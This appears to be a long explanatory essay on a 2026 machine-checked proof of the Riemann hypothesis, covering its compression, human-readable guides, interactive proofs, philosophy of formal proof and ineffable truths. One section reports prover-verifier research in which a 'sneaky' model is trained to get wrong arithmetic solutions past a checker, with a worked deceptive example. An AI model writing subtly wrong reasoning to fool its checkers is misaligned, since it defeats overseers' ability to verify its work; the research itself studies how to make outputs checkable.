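*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is an illustrated atlas that divides the proof into 14 components and links each to the Lean code. It also summarizes the argument in three steps that a reader can follow without knowing the tools.

The argument concerns a running total over the primes and their powers up to some number y, minus its expected value. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, this difference is never much larger than √y. A zero of the zeta function with real part 0.6 would eventually make the difference swing on the scale of y to the power 0.6. For y = 10²⁰, that is a hundred times √y, and the ratio grows with y.

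1. **A limit on the totals.** The proof constructs combinations of such totals that stay below y to the power ½ + 9ε, where ε can be as small as one likes. The limit holds at every point of certain stretches, such as from a million to a billion, and there are suitable stretches starting as far out as one likes.
2. **No zeros to the right.** A zero with real part above ½ would eventually break this limit, so there are none.
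3. **No zeros to the left.** Apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeros come in mirror-image pairs around ½. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner at 0.6, which the second step rules out.

The second and third steps use well-understood methods. All the difficulty is in the first, which uses chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For totals up to x, a chain has about √x links, or about a thousand for totals up to a million. A reader doesn't have to keep a thousand separate operations in mind, because the construction repeats the same kind of operation. This makes the chain easy to describe, as the odd-number rule does for the stairwell lamp. It's much harder to explain why the chain produces the limit, and the atlas refers readers to the code for that.

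### A guide with thirteen gaps

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, tried to write the argument out in full. He had a 164-page draft on 21 November and a 265-page draft the next day, and he wrote both with help from Claude and two other AI systems. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes the result as a working guide in the style of classical number theory, limited to the zeta function.

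The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that Rubinstein proves from published theorems. He reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in ordinary mathematical terms, but doesn't prove any of them outright. This still helps a reader see what the missing parts would have to establish. He also works through the simplest case completely.

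The computer checks of the Lean code do not cover a guide like this. As a warning, Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October 2026 that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. A readable version of Alpöge's proof could likewise contain a mistake that is not in the code, or prove the same theorem in a different way.

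On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Within hours, according to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it. People could read Masullo's draft, unlike Alpöge's proof, but so far they had good reason to trust only Alpöge's.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Meanwhile, about two hundred volunteers had started to shorten the code. The obvious method, deleting whatever the final theorems didn't use, hardly helped. In *Pruned or Rewritten?*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) traced which declarations (definitions, lemmas and theorems) the five main theorems depend on, directly or indirectly. In the volunteers' version, 94.8% of the declarations were in use, and deleting the rest would have saved 2.8% of the lines that declarations take up.

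On 25 November, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a much shorter proof of the same five theorems, which he had produced with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code and the readable edition about 300,000. Both passed the computer checks. Dividing 17 million by these numbers gives reductions of about 220-fold and 57-fold. That is slightly unfair, because the 17 million includes comments and blank lines and the other figures don't. With every line counted in each version, the reductions are about 154-fold and 36-fold:

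| Version | Modules | All lines | Time to read at ten seconds per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original | 175,187 | 17.4 million | 24 working years |
| Volunteers' version | 47,885 | 14.6 million | 20 working years |
| Sernau's readable edition | About 800 | 477,000 | 8 working months |
| Sernau's compact edition | About 800 | 113,000 | 2 working months |

Jay reports Sernau's account of his method, which is brief. Sernau expanded the definitions until he had one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications in it, and then packed it into new definitions. This exposed repetition that the boundaries between files had hidden. Some parts needed completely new arguments.

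The result is almost entirely new text. Takamatsu and colleagues compared the names and statements of its 26,018 declarations with those in the volunteers' version and found 47 matches. Sernau had deliberately kept nine of these, the main theorems and the definitions needed to state them. The comparison would miss a reworded lemma, so more of the mathematics may have survived than the count suggests.

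Nearly everything in the volunteers' version was necessary to that version, yet a proof one-thirtieth as long existed. So people who argue that some results have no short explanation can't establish this just by showing that every part of a machine's reasoning contributes to its answer.

Jay estimates that the compact edition would come to a little under 1,300 pages, scaling down from 250,000 for the original. The same calculation with the corrected figure of 60,000 gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because a line of compressed code probably takes more words to explain than a line of the original. Nobody had explained the new version either. Takamatsu and colleagues quote its documentation: "No mathematician has read it through".

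### Where the readers have got to

The newest attempts start from the shorter proof. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2 December 2026), the mathematician Olga Holtz builds on Alpöge's proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide to give a short derivation of the hypothesis. She averages a weighted sum over certain primes and evaluates the average only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. A zero with real part above ½ would still leave a trace in these samples. She reduces the rest of the problem to a single arithmetic estimate and says that she does not derive the bound it needs.

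So the atlas, Rubinstein and Holtz all stop at roughly the same point. People can now read in ordinary mathematical language why a certain estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, but they still depend on the code for the proof of the estimate. One would expect this gap after twelve days, because the estimate is the new and difficult part and draws on several specialised fields at once. Alpöge himself wrote that he had not mastered all the mathematics around it. The gap therefore does not by itself show that part of the result is too large for human language.

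Other people are still working on it. A programmer with the username tamnd is writing a version of the Lean proof as a book, *The Riemann Handbook*. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. According to Torres's summary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

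### Machine results that are already short

Other machine-assisted proofs arrived in a more readable form. On the day of the release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results from most to least "digested", with the Riemann proof last. Alpöge was an author of all three. The most digested was a proof that the Euler equations for an ideal fluid can break down in finite time. Alpöge and two colleagues had written it in ordinary mathematics with heavy use of AI, and it also had a Lean version.

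Twelve days later, Anthropic posted a paper signed by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The question is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable, complex Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. The paper constructs a counterexample. It is five pages long, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

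The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture is even easier to check. The conjecture was about maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near a point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one. A counterexample can be checked by calculating the map's determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. People using the AI model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions by July 2026. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

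The title of Tao's article implies that even a result this short needed digesting. A much older example shows why. Pierre de Fermat believed that 2³² + 1 was prime, and Leonhard Euler refuted him with one line of arithmetic: 4,294,967,297 = 641 × 6,700,417. Anyone can check the multiplication, but it doesn't explain how Euler found 641. He explained that any prime factor of this number must be one more than a multiple of 64. That leaves few candidates, and 641 is the fifth prime of this form. Including this explanation makes the argument longer but helps the reader understand it.

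The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is at the other extreme. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that it is possible to colour each number from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. One example of such a colouring is enough to prove the first part. To prove the second, a computer worked through an enormous number of cases and produced a record of about 200 terabytes, some 3,000 times the size of the exported form of Alpöge's original proof. The record contains no explanation of why the limit is 7,824, whereas Alpöge's proof contains an argument with recognisable steps that the atlas could map.

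### Is understanding a matter of compression?

If the same theorem can have a proof of 17 million lines and one of 76,000, the shorter one may simply be easier to understand. Letovsky (2026) makes a similar proposal in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, which suggests measuring a proof's comprehensibility by its size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. This measure doesn't count anything already in the library, because the proof can refer to it by name.

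Suppose a proof repeats the same 40-line argument 300 times, taking up 12,000 lines. Stating the argument once as a lemma and citing it in one line each time reduces this to 340 lines, or to 300 if the lemma is already in the library. Letovsky thinks a machine can make a proof larger and harder to follow by failing to introduce such lemmas. He also argues that other qualities mathematicians admire, including elegance and symmetry, often make a proof shorter.

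His doctoral thesis in the 1980s applied the same idea to computer programs. He wrote software that searched a program for known patterns and replaced each one with its name, sometimes after expanding parts of the program to make the patterns visible. Sernau describes a very similar process of expanding the definitions and packing them up again, and its success is some evidence that much of the length of Alpöge's proof came from poor packing.

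Letovsky also cites *Compression is all you need* (2026), in which Aksenov and colleagues develop a theory of mathematics as a whole along these lines. In one of their models, the interesting lemmas and theorems are logarithmically scarce among all possible ones and are distinguished by how much they compress. A few well-chosen names can make an expression much shorter. Writing 999,999 as a row of strokes takes 999,999 symbols, but adding five new symbols, for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, reduces that to 54. A good library of known results also makes new proofs easier to find. A theorem might be twenty steps from known results but thousands of steps from the axioms, and the number of routes to search multiplies with every step.

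The Riemann proof also offers evidence against using size alone. The clearest evidence is that Sernau's readable edition is about four times as long as his compact one, because his team added structure, documentation and guides for human readers. Short code can also hide reasoning. In Lean, a single word can instruct the computer to find a step, which shortens the proof without showing the step to the reader.

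Another problem is that the line count leaves out the library material a proof relies on, which readers may not know. Takamatsu and colleagues counted the distinct items the proofs use from Mathlib and Lean's other libraries. Between the volunteers' version and Sernau's, the number of declarations fell 33-fold, but the number of library items fell only by about half, from 69,633 to 32,220, so the rewriting removed far more text than background knowledge. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Few people know all of that, so for most mathematicians the proof is effectively longer than the line count suggests, and how much longer depends on what they already know.

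Measuring size by Kolmogorov complexity would not help either, since a short program could in principle find a proof of any provable theorem by trying every possible text in order of length. Letovsky avoids this problem by counting only what remains after patterns have been given names. He also allows that there may be criteria besides size, and that it may be worth distinguishing comprehensibility from insight.

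Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, writes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that proofs have served as a proxy for mathematicians' real goal of furthering human understanding, and that a proof machines produce without that understanding is a worse proxy. He therefore proposes that mathematicians define what counts as a "motivated explanation" and give good ones the kind of academic credit that new proofs have traditionally earned. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao similarly calls for mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on digesting proofs, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

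The best proof to read may be neither the first nor the shortest. In 1799, Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to argue that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree using only arithmetic and roots. His argument had a gap, and most mathematicians ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel published a six-page proof in 1824. He condensed it to save on printing costs, and readers found it hard to follow. He published a longer version two years later.

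## Can someone know a result is true without following the reasons?

Programs verified the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, long before anyone could explain why it works, but they had to check every line. Computer scientists have also found ways to confirm the answer to an enormous calculation by exchanging a few short messages, without repeating the calculation or reading a record of it.

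### Checking a sum without adding it up

Computer scientists call these methods interactive proofs. A powerful computer, the prover, gives an answer. A person or a much weaker computer, the verifier, asks the prover questions, some of them chosen at random. Completeness means that a prover with a correct answer can convince the verifier. Soundness means that the verifier almost never accepts a false answer, whatever the prover sends.

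The sum-check protocol is a good example. *Fast Sum-Check Proving* credits it to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan in 1992. Take the formula g = x₁x₂ + x₃, where each variable is 0 or 1. The prover claims that the values of g over all eight settings add up to 6. This is easy to confirm by hand, since x₃ adds 1 in four of the settings and x₁x₂ adds 1 in two. The verifier can also confirm it without adding up the eight values:

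1. The prover leaves the first variable open as X and adds up g over the four settings of the other two. It sends the result, 2X + 2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 2 and 4, and confirms that 2 + 4 = 6. It then picks a number, 5, for which 2X + 2 gives 12.
2. The prover sets the first variable to 5, leaves the second open and sends 10X + 1. The verifier confirms that 1 + 11 = 12 and picks 3, which gives 31.
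3. The prover sets the first two variables to 5 and 3 and sends 15 + X. The verifier confirms that 15 + 16 = 31 and picks 7, which gives 22.
4. The verifier calculates g(5, 3, 7) = 5 × 3 + 7 = 22 for itself. The numbers match, so it accepts the claim.

Suppose the prover had claimed 7 instead. The correct line, 2X + 2, would fail the first check, so the prover would have to send a different one, such as 3X + 2, which passes because 2 + 5 = 7. Two different straight lines meet in at most one place, and these meet at X = 0. If the verifier picks 5, the false line gives 17 and the true one gives 12, so the prover has to defend another false number in the next round. Unless a pick lands where the true and false lines meet, the error remains until the verifier calculates g itself and sees that the numbers don't match.

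In practice, the verifier picks numbers at random from a large finite field, a set of numbers whose arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock. Katz's *ZK Proofs* shows that the chance of a false claim surviving is at most the sum of each variable's highest power divided by the size of the field. For thirty variables, each to the first power, and a field of about 2⁶¹ numbers, the chance is less than one in 70 quadrillion. Adding up the values directly would take more than a billion steps, but the protocol takes only thirty rounds because the number of rounds grows with the number of variables, not the number of cases.

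The protocol can spare the verifier a long calculation, but the last step is quick only if g has a short formula, which the protocol doesn't provide. For a coin-toss lamp, the formula would have to contain the whole table of settings, and calculating even one value would take about as long as adding up the entries.

Thaler argues in *Sum-check Is All You Need* (2025) that the fastest SNARKs depend on the sum-check protocol. A SNARK is a short certificate that a computer carried out a calculation correctly, and anyone can check it later without putting questions to the prover. In principle, someone who had run a checker on the whole Riemann proof could publish such a certificate, and a reader could confirm the outcome without having the code. A short message could then give the reader the theorem and very strong grounds for believing it, but the reader would learn nothing more about prime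 numbers.

A one-in-70-quadrillion chance of error is not certainty, but ordinary proofs don't offer certainty either. In *Proofs for a Price*, the philosopher Silvia De Toffoli (2024) points out that people can't tell whether a proof is correct just by looking at it, and that they make mistakes when they check one. Riehl, in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, gives the example of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to pack equal balls, which Thomas Hales announced a proof of in 1998. Twelve referees worked on the proof for four years, then reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales and a large team later produced a formal proof.

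### From the four-colour theorem to neural networks

Philosophers began arguing about such cases in the 1970s, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to 1,834 cases, too many for anyone to check by hand, and had a computer check them. In 1979, Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning short and clear enough for a person to read and check. People who accepted the four-colour theorem relied on the belief that carefully written programs give true answers. Since that belief comes from experience with machines, he concluded that some mathematical knowledge now rested partly on experiment.

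Tyler Burge answered in 1998 by comparing the computer with memory. A mathematician on page 50 of a proof relies on her memory of proving a lemma on page 10. She doesn't test her memory by experiment, and nobody thinks that relying on it makes her theorem an experimental result. Appel and Haken's program likewise carried out reasoning that they understood and could have done themselves with enough time. On this view, their knowledge was still mathematical, although they would have had to give it up if they had found the computer faulty.

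Burge's answer doesn't extend easily to neural networks. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know everything about it that matters for trusting the result. Appel and Haken's program was opaque in this sense because nobody followed its whole run. But Appel and Haken knew its rules and could have said at any moment which case it was checking and how. People can read every weight in a neural network and still not know why its answers are right.

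If a network only reports that a theorem is true, people can judge the claim only by the network's past record, as with the chess engine's quiet move. But if the network also writes a formal proof, people can run it through a separate checker that follows simple rules they understand, such as accepting B once the proof has established A and "A implies B". They then don't need to trust the network or know how it found the proof. So people can be justified in believing an opaque model's results, provided the results come with something checkable. Theorems often do, but loan decisions and medical predictions usually don't.

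Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, stresses in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that a person must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the mathematics people think it does. This is fairly quick for the Riemann hypothesis, but it could take much longer for a theorem about objects that specialists defined last year.

Idrissi also describes a weaker check. When a language model gives him a promising argument in ordinary prose, he asks two or three other models to find mistakes in it before he reads it himself. The models tend to make related errors, so he doesn't count their agreement as independent confirmation. He would keep checking even if a model had performed well in the past, since it may behave differently after an update or on a new subject.

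### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

Some philosophers think that a checker's approval, however reliable, is the wrong kind of reason to believe a theorem. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must contain ideas that experts can understand, discuss and pass on. They say mathematicians value proofs because proofs give reasons to believe a theorem that don't depend on testimony, meaning the word of a trusted source. A mathematician can, in principle, go back over the argument alone.

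The opposing view is that a checked formal proof is enough to know a result is true. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib in effect took this position when they declared "full confidence" in the Riemann proof (quoted in Landymore). Stepan Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, recalls in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026) that about a hundred years ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. This definition is consistent with the opposing view because it doesn't mention a reader. By this standard, Alpöge's files have a better claim to be a proof than almost any journal article. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article written strictly in Hilbert's system.

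Nesterov compares formal proofs with software. Programs that play chess or tell cats from dogs use long sequences of calculations that nobody can explain, yet people accept them as programs because they run. It would be consistent to accept a formal proof because it passes a proof checker.

Defenders of formal proof can answer the complaint about testimony by pointing out that anyone with a computer can run a checker, and a sceptic can write a new one. De Toffoli and Duede grant that mathematicians have to trust one another when they use tools from outside their expertise. A number theorist who cites a 300-page paper she hasn't read is also relying on testimony, and that paper has probably been checked less thoroughly than a machine-checked proof.

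De Toffoli and Duede still have a strong reply, which is that the number theorist could read the 300 pages if she began to doubt them, while a person who doubts the checker can only run another program. They also point out that the ideas in a proof sustain the subject because mathematicians reuse them elsewhere, and a checker's "yes" contains no such ideas.

That reply is convincing about understanding but less so about warrant, and De Toffoli's earlier work gives some support to the other side. In *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, De Toffoli (2021) argues that careful mathematicians sometimes make mistakes through no fault of their own, and that requiring a genuine proof sets the bar for justified belief too high. If an argument with an undetected flaw can justify someone's belief in a theorem, it would be odd to deny that relying on several independently written checkers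 can too. The remaining dispute is largely about which achievement should be called a "proof".

People can use a theorem they know is true without understanding its proof. In 1976, Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to work only if the Riemann hypothesis also holds for Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's proof covers those functions, so a programmer can now rely on Miller's test in every case without reading the proof.

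### What mathematicians want besides certainty

The best-known case for putting understanding first is William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1993). He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem came from people's desire to understand it and had little to do with doubts about whether it was true. He compared this to beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list.

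Thurston also writes that, within a specialty, one mathematician can often explain the solution of a major problem to another in minutes. A talk on the same proof takes an hour, and a paper of 15 or 20 pages takes specialists hours or days to read. He attributes the difference to the "wide channels" of conversation, in which people draw, gesture and ask about what they don't understand. The writer of a paper has to translate ideas into symbols and logic, and the reader has to translate them back.

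He says that this speed is possible only between people who already share a body of knowledge and techniques, so his account gives less support than it may seem to for the argument that words are too narrow. Most of the audience gets little from an average talk for mathematicians from other fields, even though the speaker can gesture and draw just as freely. A few minutes are enough for a colleague, much as a short prompt is enough for someone who already has a model to reproduce its internal state.

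*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote Thurston's essay without mentioning that he was answering an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, which had used his work on geometry as an example of insight announced without a full proof. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that he had steered the discussion away from the importance of proof in the written record. They discussed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts quickly believed because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. That version had a gap, which Wiles took about a year to close with Richard Taylor's help. A person can therefore understand the ideas of a proof well and still lack sufficient grounds for believing the theorem.

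*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be a valuable source of knowledge. Wiles's first version illustrates why it isn't necessary, since number theorists learned a great deal from it despite the gap.

The large number of machine results in 2026 led many mathematicians to say what they wanted from a proof. Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means being able to "make it fit in your brain" well enough to reproduce the result from the idea. He can tell without a calculator that 131 × 137 isn't four million, because the product of two odd numbers can't be even. A calculator would also show that the answer is wrong, but it wouldn't show a reason that applies to every pair of odd numbers.

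Idrissi thinks that knowing a statement is true is valuable, sometimes enormously so, even if the proof teaches him nothing. But if an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years and he still couldn't see why the answer was true, he would regard the work as unfinished.

David Bessis thinks that even the theorem is often the less important part. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes one of his best results, which takes only a few pages to prove once the right definitions are in place. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding concepts that made it easy to express. In this case, the new definitions contributed more to understanding than the proof did. Bessis never submitted the result to a journal, but other mathematicians adopted his definitions, which later appeared in a 700-page book.

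András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, warns in *AI and Mathematics* (2026) against valuing the researcher's own understanding too highly. Some mathematicians want to keep certain problems off limits to AI. He asks how people would react if cancer researchers turned down a cure because they preferred the insight from slow experiments. He argues that the goal is to increase public knowledge, and that an AI's proof makes its new techniques available for everyone to study. But his argument is about proofs that people can read as well as check, and millions of lines of almost uncommented code are much harder to read than to check.

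### Training models to write for weaker readers

If a checker can justify believing a result but mathematicians also want the reasons, one option is to train models to write reasoning that people can check themselves. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school arithmetic problems. They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any mistakes.

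OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes training a model from the GPT-4 family with rewards only for correct final answers. The model's accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from before the training.

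The researchers then set up a game based on interactive proofs. A small model, trained with roughly a thousandth of the large model's computing power, acted as the verifier and learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The large model played both a "helpful" prover, rewarded when the verifier accepted its correct solutions, and a "sneaky" prover, rewarded when the verifier accepted its wrong ones. The researchers retrained the verifier on solutions from both provers and repeated the process for several rounds.

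In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, it used the father's multiplier of five for Shawna too, which made her 15 and her father 75. Every multiplication in this later solution is correct, so a hurried reader could easily miss the mistake.

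The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate over the rounds, and people judged them faster and more accurately, although only the small model had judged solutions during training. But OpenAI reports that training for legibility as well as correctness achieved only half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% with the first method and about 80% with the second.

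The guarantee is also much weaker than in the sum-check protocol, where the limit on the chance of error holds against every possible prover. Kirchner and colleagues could test their verifiers only against particular attacks. Training also became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and solutions were hard to read when the two had equal power, although the researchers say better settings might have helped.

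Kim and Lee tried to avoid losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to get the right answer. The other, a translator, rewrites the finished solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the same answer. On 1,024 test problems, the first model was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A single model trained to be both correct and checkable reached only 22.3%, though they suggest this may be partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution.

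This is encouraging, but the models were small and Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people. Their translator counts as faithful if its final answer matches the original, so it may reach that answer through different reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether a solution is legible enough for a reader to check the answer and whether it reflects how the model found it. Such training can give people reasons they can follow for accepting an answer without revealing the model's procedure.

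Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, examined how useful existing models' written reasoning is to weaker models. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning by 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They gave two much weaker models the beginning of each piece, cut off at different points, and recorded how often those models then reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, ranked eleventh of the 12 in how much its reasoning helped.

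One exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was the third most accurate model and helped weaker models the most, so a strong model can still be a good guide. It also wrote at length and repeated itself. OpenReasoning-32B, which came second, used an average of 5,716 tokens, while Gemma-3-12B, which came seventh, used 686. Length didn't explain most of the ranking, but weaker models often need steps that shorter explanations leave out. The readers in this study were all programs, so people might rank the models differently.

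*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) suggests one reason why mathematicians find AI proofs unintuitive. In its experiments, AI tended to build proofs from explicit sequences of operations where a person might use a higher-level theorem, and it gave equal weight to every result it could cite. Readers therefore get little sense of which steps matter.

*Danus* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that build up a network of verified facts and then write a paper from it. The most faithful paper would list every fact the theorem depends on, but a list of hundreds of facts would be unreadable. A readable paper has to explain its aims, change the order and leave out routine details. This rewriting introduced far more errors than the network of facts contained. Typically the results and the overall route were correct, but the written reasoning went wrong where the system had compressed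 several facts into one. The developers now have the system write for readability first and then run the finished text through the verifier. This removed most of the errors, and the changes people still had to make were mainly to notation and citation format.

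## Are there truths that no human language can state?

A model can learn to write for weaker readers only if its reasons can be put into words at all. Some philosophers think there are truths people could never state in any language, because human minds cannot think them. They call such truths ineffable.

Hofweber, in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, separates truths that no human language can state from truths that are merely too long to state. His example of the second kind is a truth that gives the distance between every two grains of sand on Earth. He puts the number of grains at about 10²⁴, which gives about 5 × 10⁴⁷ distances. Reading them out at one per second would take about 10³⁰ times the age of the universe. But anyone could state any one of the distances, so people lack only the time and memory to state them all. Hofweber calls such a truth "de facto ineffable". A completely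 ineffable truth is one that people could not think or say even with unlimited time and memory.

A truth may also require a concept that people don't have yet. Nobody could have stated quantum mechanics in the languages of a thousand years ago, but physicists have since invented the concepts and students now learn them. Hofweber uses what he calls the incommunicability test to tell this case from complete ineffability. He imagines a being who understands the truth and speaks our language fluently. If the being could explain the truth to us with enough effort, the truth is not beyond us in principle.

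He also sets aside two things that people often confuse with ineffable truths. Someone who says "I can't tell you how happy I am" can describe the happiness ("very, very happy") but can't make the listener feel it. And nobody will ever know whether the number of grains of sand on Earth was odd or even on 18 February 1923, though either answer is easy to state.

### Can people say everything they can think?

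John Searle, a philosopher of language, proposed in 1969 that "whatever can be meant can be said". He called this the principle of expressibility. According to Navarro-Reyes (2009) in *Can We Say What We Mean?*, Searle claimed that a speaker who lacks the right words could always learn more of the language or extend it.

It's hard to imagine a counterexample to Searle's principle that whatever can be meant can be said, since anyone who offered one would have to state the unsayable thought. Such thoughts could still exist, because a general argument can prove that things of some kind exist without identifying any of them. For example, there are far fewer short programs than long strings, so most long strings can't be produced by a short program, even though no general method can prove this of a particular string. Searle's principle also covers only what a speaker can mean, so it doesn't apply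 to truths that nobody can think, if there are any.

The philosopher Jerrold Katz made a stronger claim in the 1970s, called effability, that every natural language has a sentence for every proposition. Katz used "proposition" to mean what a sentence means, and he counted every possible thought as one. *Philosophy and Translatability* (Enos, 2022) traces similar ideas to earlier linguists. Edward Sapir wrote in 1924 that the languages of the Inuit had all the grammar needed to express Kant's philosophy and lacked only the vocabulary. Roman Jakobson pointed out in 1959 that speakers of Chukchee, a Siberian language, had called a screw a "rotating nail" and chalk "writing soap".

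Katz's evidence was that speakers nearly always find a sentence that expresses their thought, and blame themselves rather than the language when they don't. The linguist Edward Keenan replied that everyone has papers they started and never finished, and asked how Katz could know that the writer was at fault.

Linguists have also looked for something that one language can say and another can't. According to the blog post *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning*, a single counterexample would refute effability, and nobody has produced one. Enos, however, thinks the evidence seriously damages Katz's exact formulation, though it is often hard to interpret. For instance, the linguist Amy Rose Deal reported in 2011 that Nez Perce, a Native American language, has no way to express "must", but she later accepted a version of the view that all languages are translatable.

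Even if every human language could express the same things, they might all share the same gaps. Sapir left this possibility open. Katz ruled it out, but he thought that creatures with greater mental abilities could use English or French to express propositions that no human could grasp. On his view, then, English could state truths that no human could understand.

### A language nobody could translate

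Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s that people could in principle translate any language into their own. To treat a stranger's noises as speech, a listener has to work out what the stranger believes and what the noises mean. The only way to start is to match some of the noises with situations in which the listener would say something similar. If many matches succeed, the listener can use them to interpret the rest, but if none ever does, the listener has no reason to think that the stranger is speaking. Davidson also thought that people can't understand what it would be for a sentence to be true unless they can translate it into a language they know.

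This is a good argument against claiming to have found an untranslatable language. It's less convincing as an argument that none exists, because the listener might simply be unable to understand the language. Thomas Nagel objected along these lines in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Some people have a permanent mental age of nine and will never understand general relativity. If everyone were like that, one of them might suggest that there were truths none of them could grasp, and be right. If the others followed Davidson's reasoning, they would dismiss the suggestion as meaningless.

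### Bees, chimpanzees and people

Hofweber makes a similar comparison with a honeybee, which can represent where the nectar is but not that Greece has an economic crisis. We can imagine beings as far beyond us as we are beyond the bee, who could list facts that we can't represent. Those facts would exist even if the beings didn't.

Other philosophers have tried to explain where such limits would come from. Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that if a mind's innate make-up restricts which concepts it can acquire, there will be thoughts it can't have. He knew of no theory of how people acquire concepts that avoided such a restriction. Colin McGinn applied the idea to consciousness in 1989. He thought that some property of the brain explains consciousness but that human beings may be unable to form a concept of that property, as a monkey can't form the concept of an electron. Hofweber remarks that it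 isn't clear whether McGinn's limit is on what people can represent or only on what they can understand. People can easily state McGinn's claim that such a property exists.

Evolution gives a further reason to expect limits, but what a mind evolved to do is a poor guide to where those limits are. Human minds developed to deal with medium-sized, fairly stable objects, such as things to eat and things to avoid, so it would be surprising if they could represent everything. Yet the same minds now describe particles that behave nothing like those objects.

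Nobody can teach a chimpanzee what a prime number is. People disagree about whether a more capable mind could have concepts that humans, similarly, can't learn.

Those who doubt that such truths exist think that language separates humans from other animals, but that no similar gap separates humans from more capable minds. A person with language, paper and time can define new words, write down what won't fit in memory and work through a problem in steps. Similarly, a slow computer with enough storage can run any program that a fast one can. Someone who would never have discovered a law of physics can still use the equation once someone else has written it down, and people routinely understand long novels that they couldn't recite.

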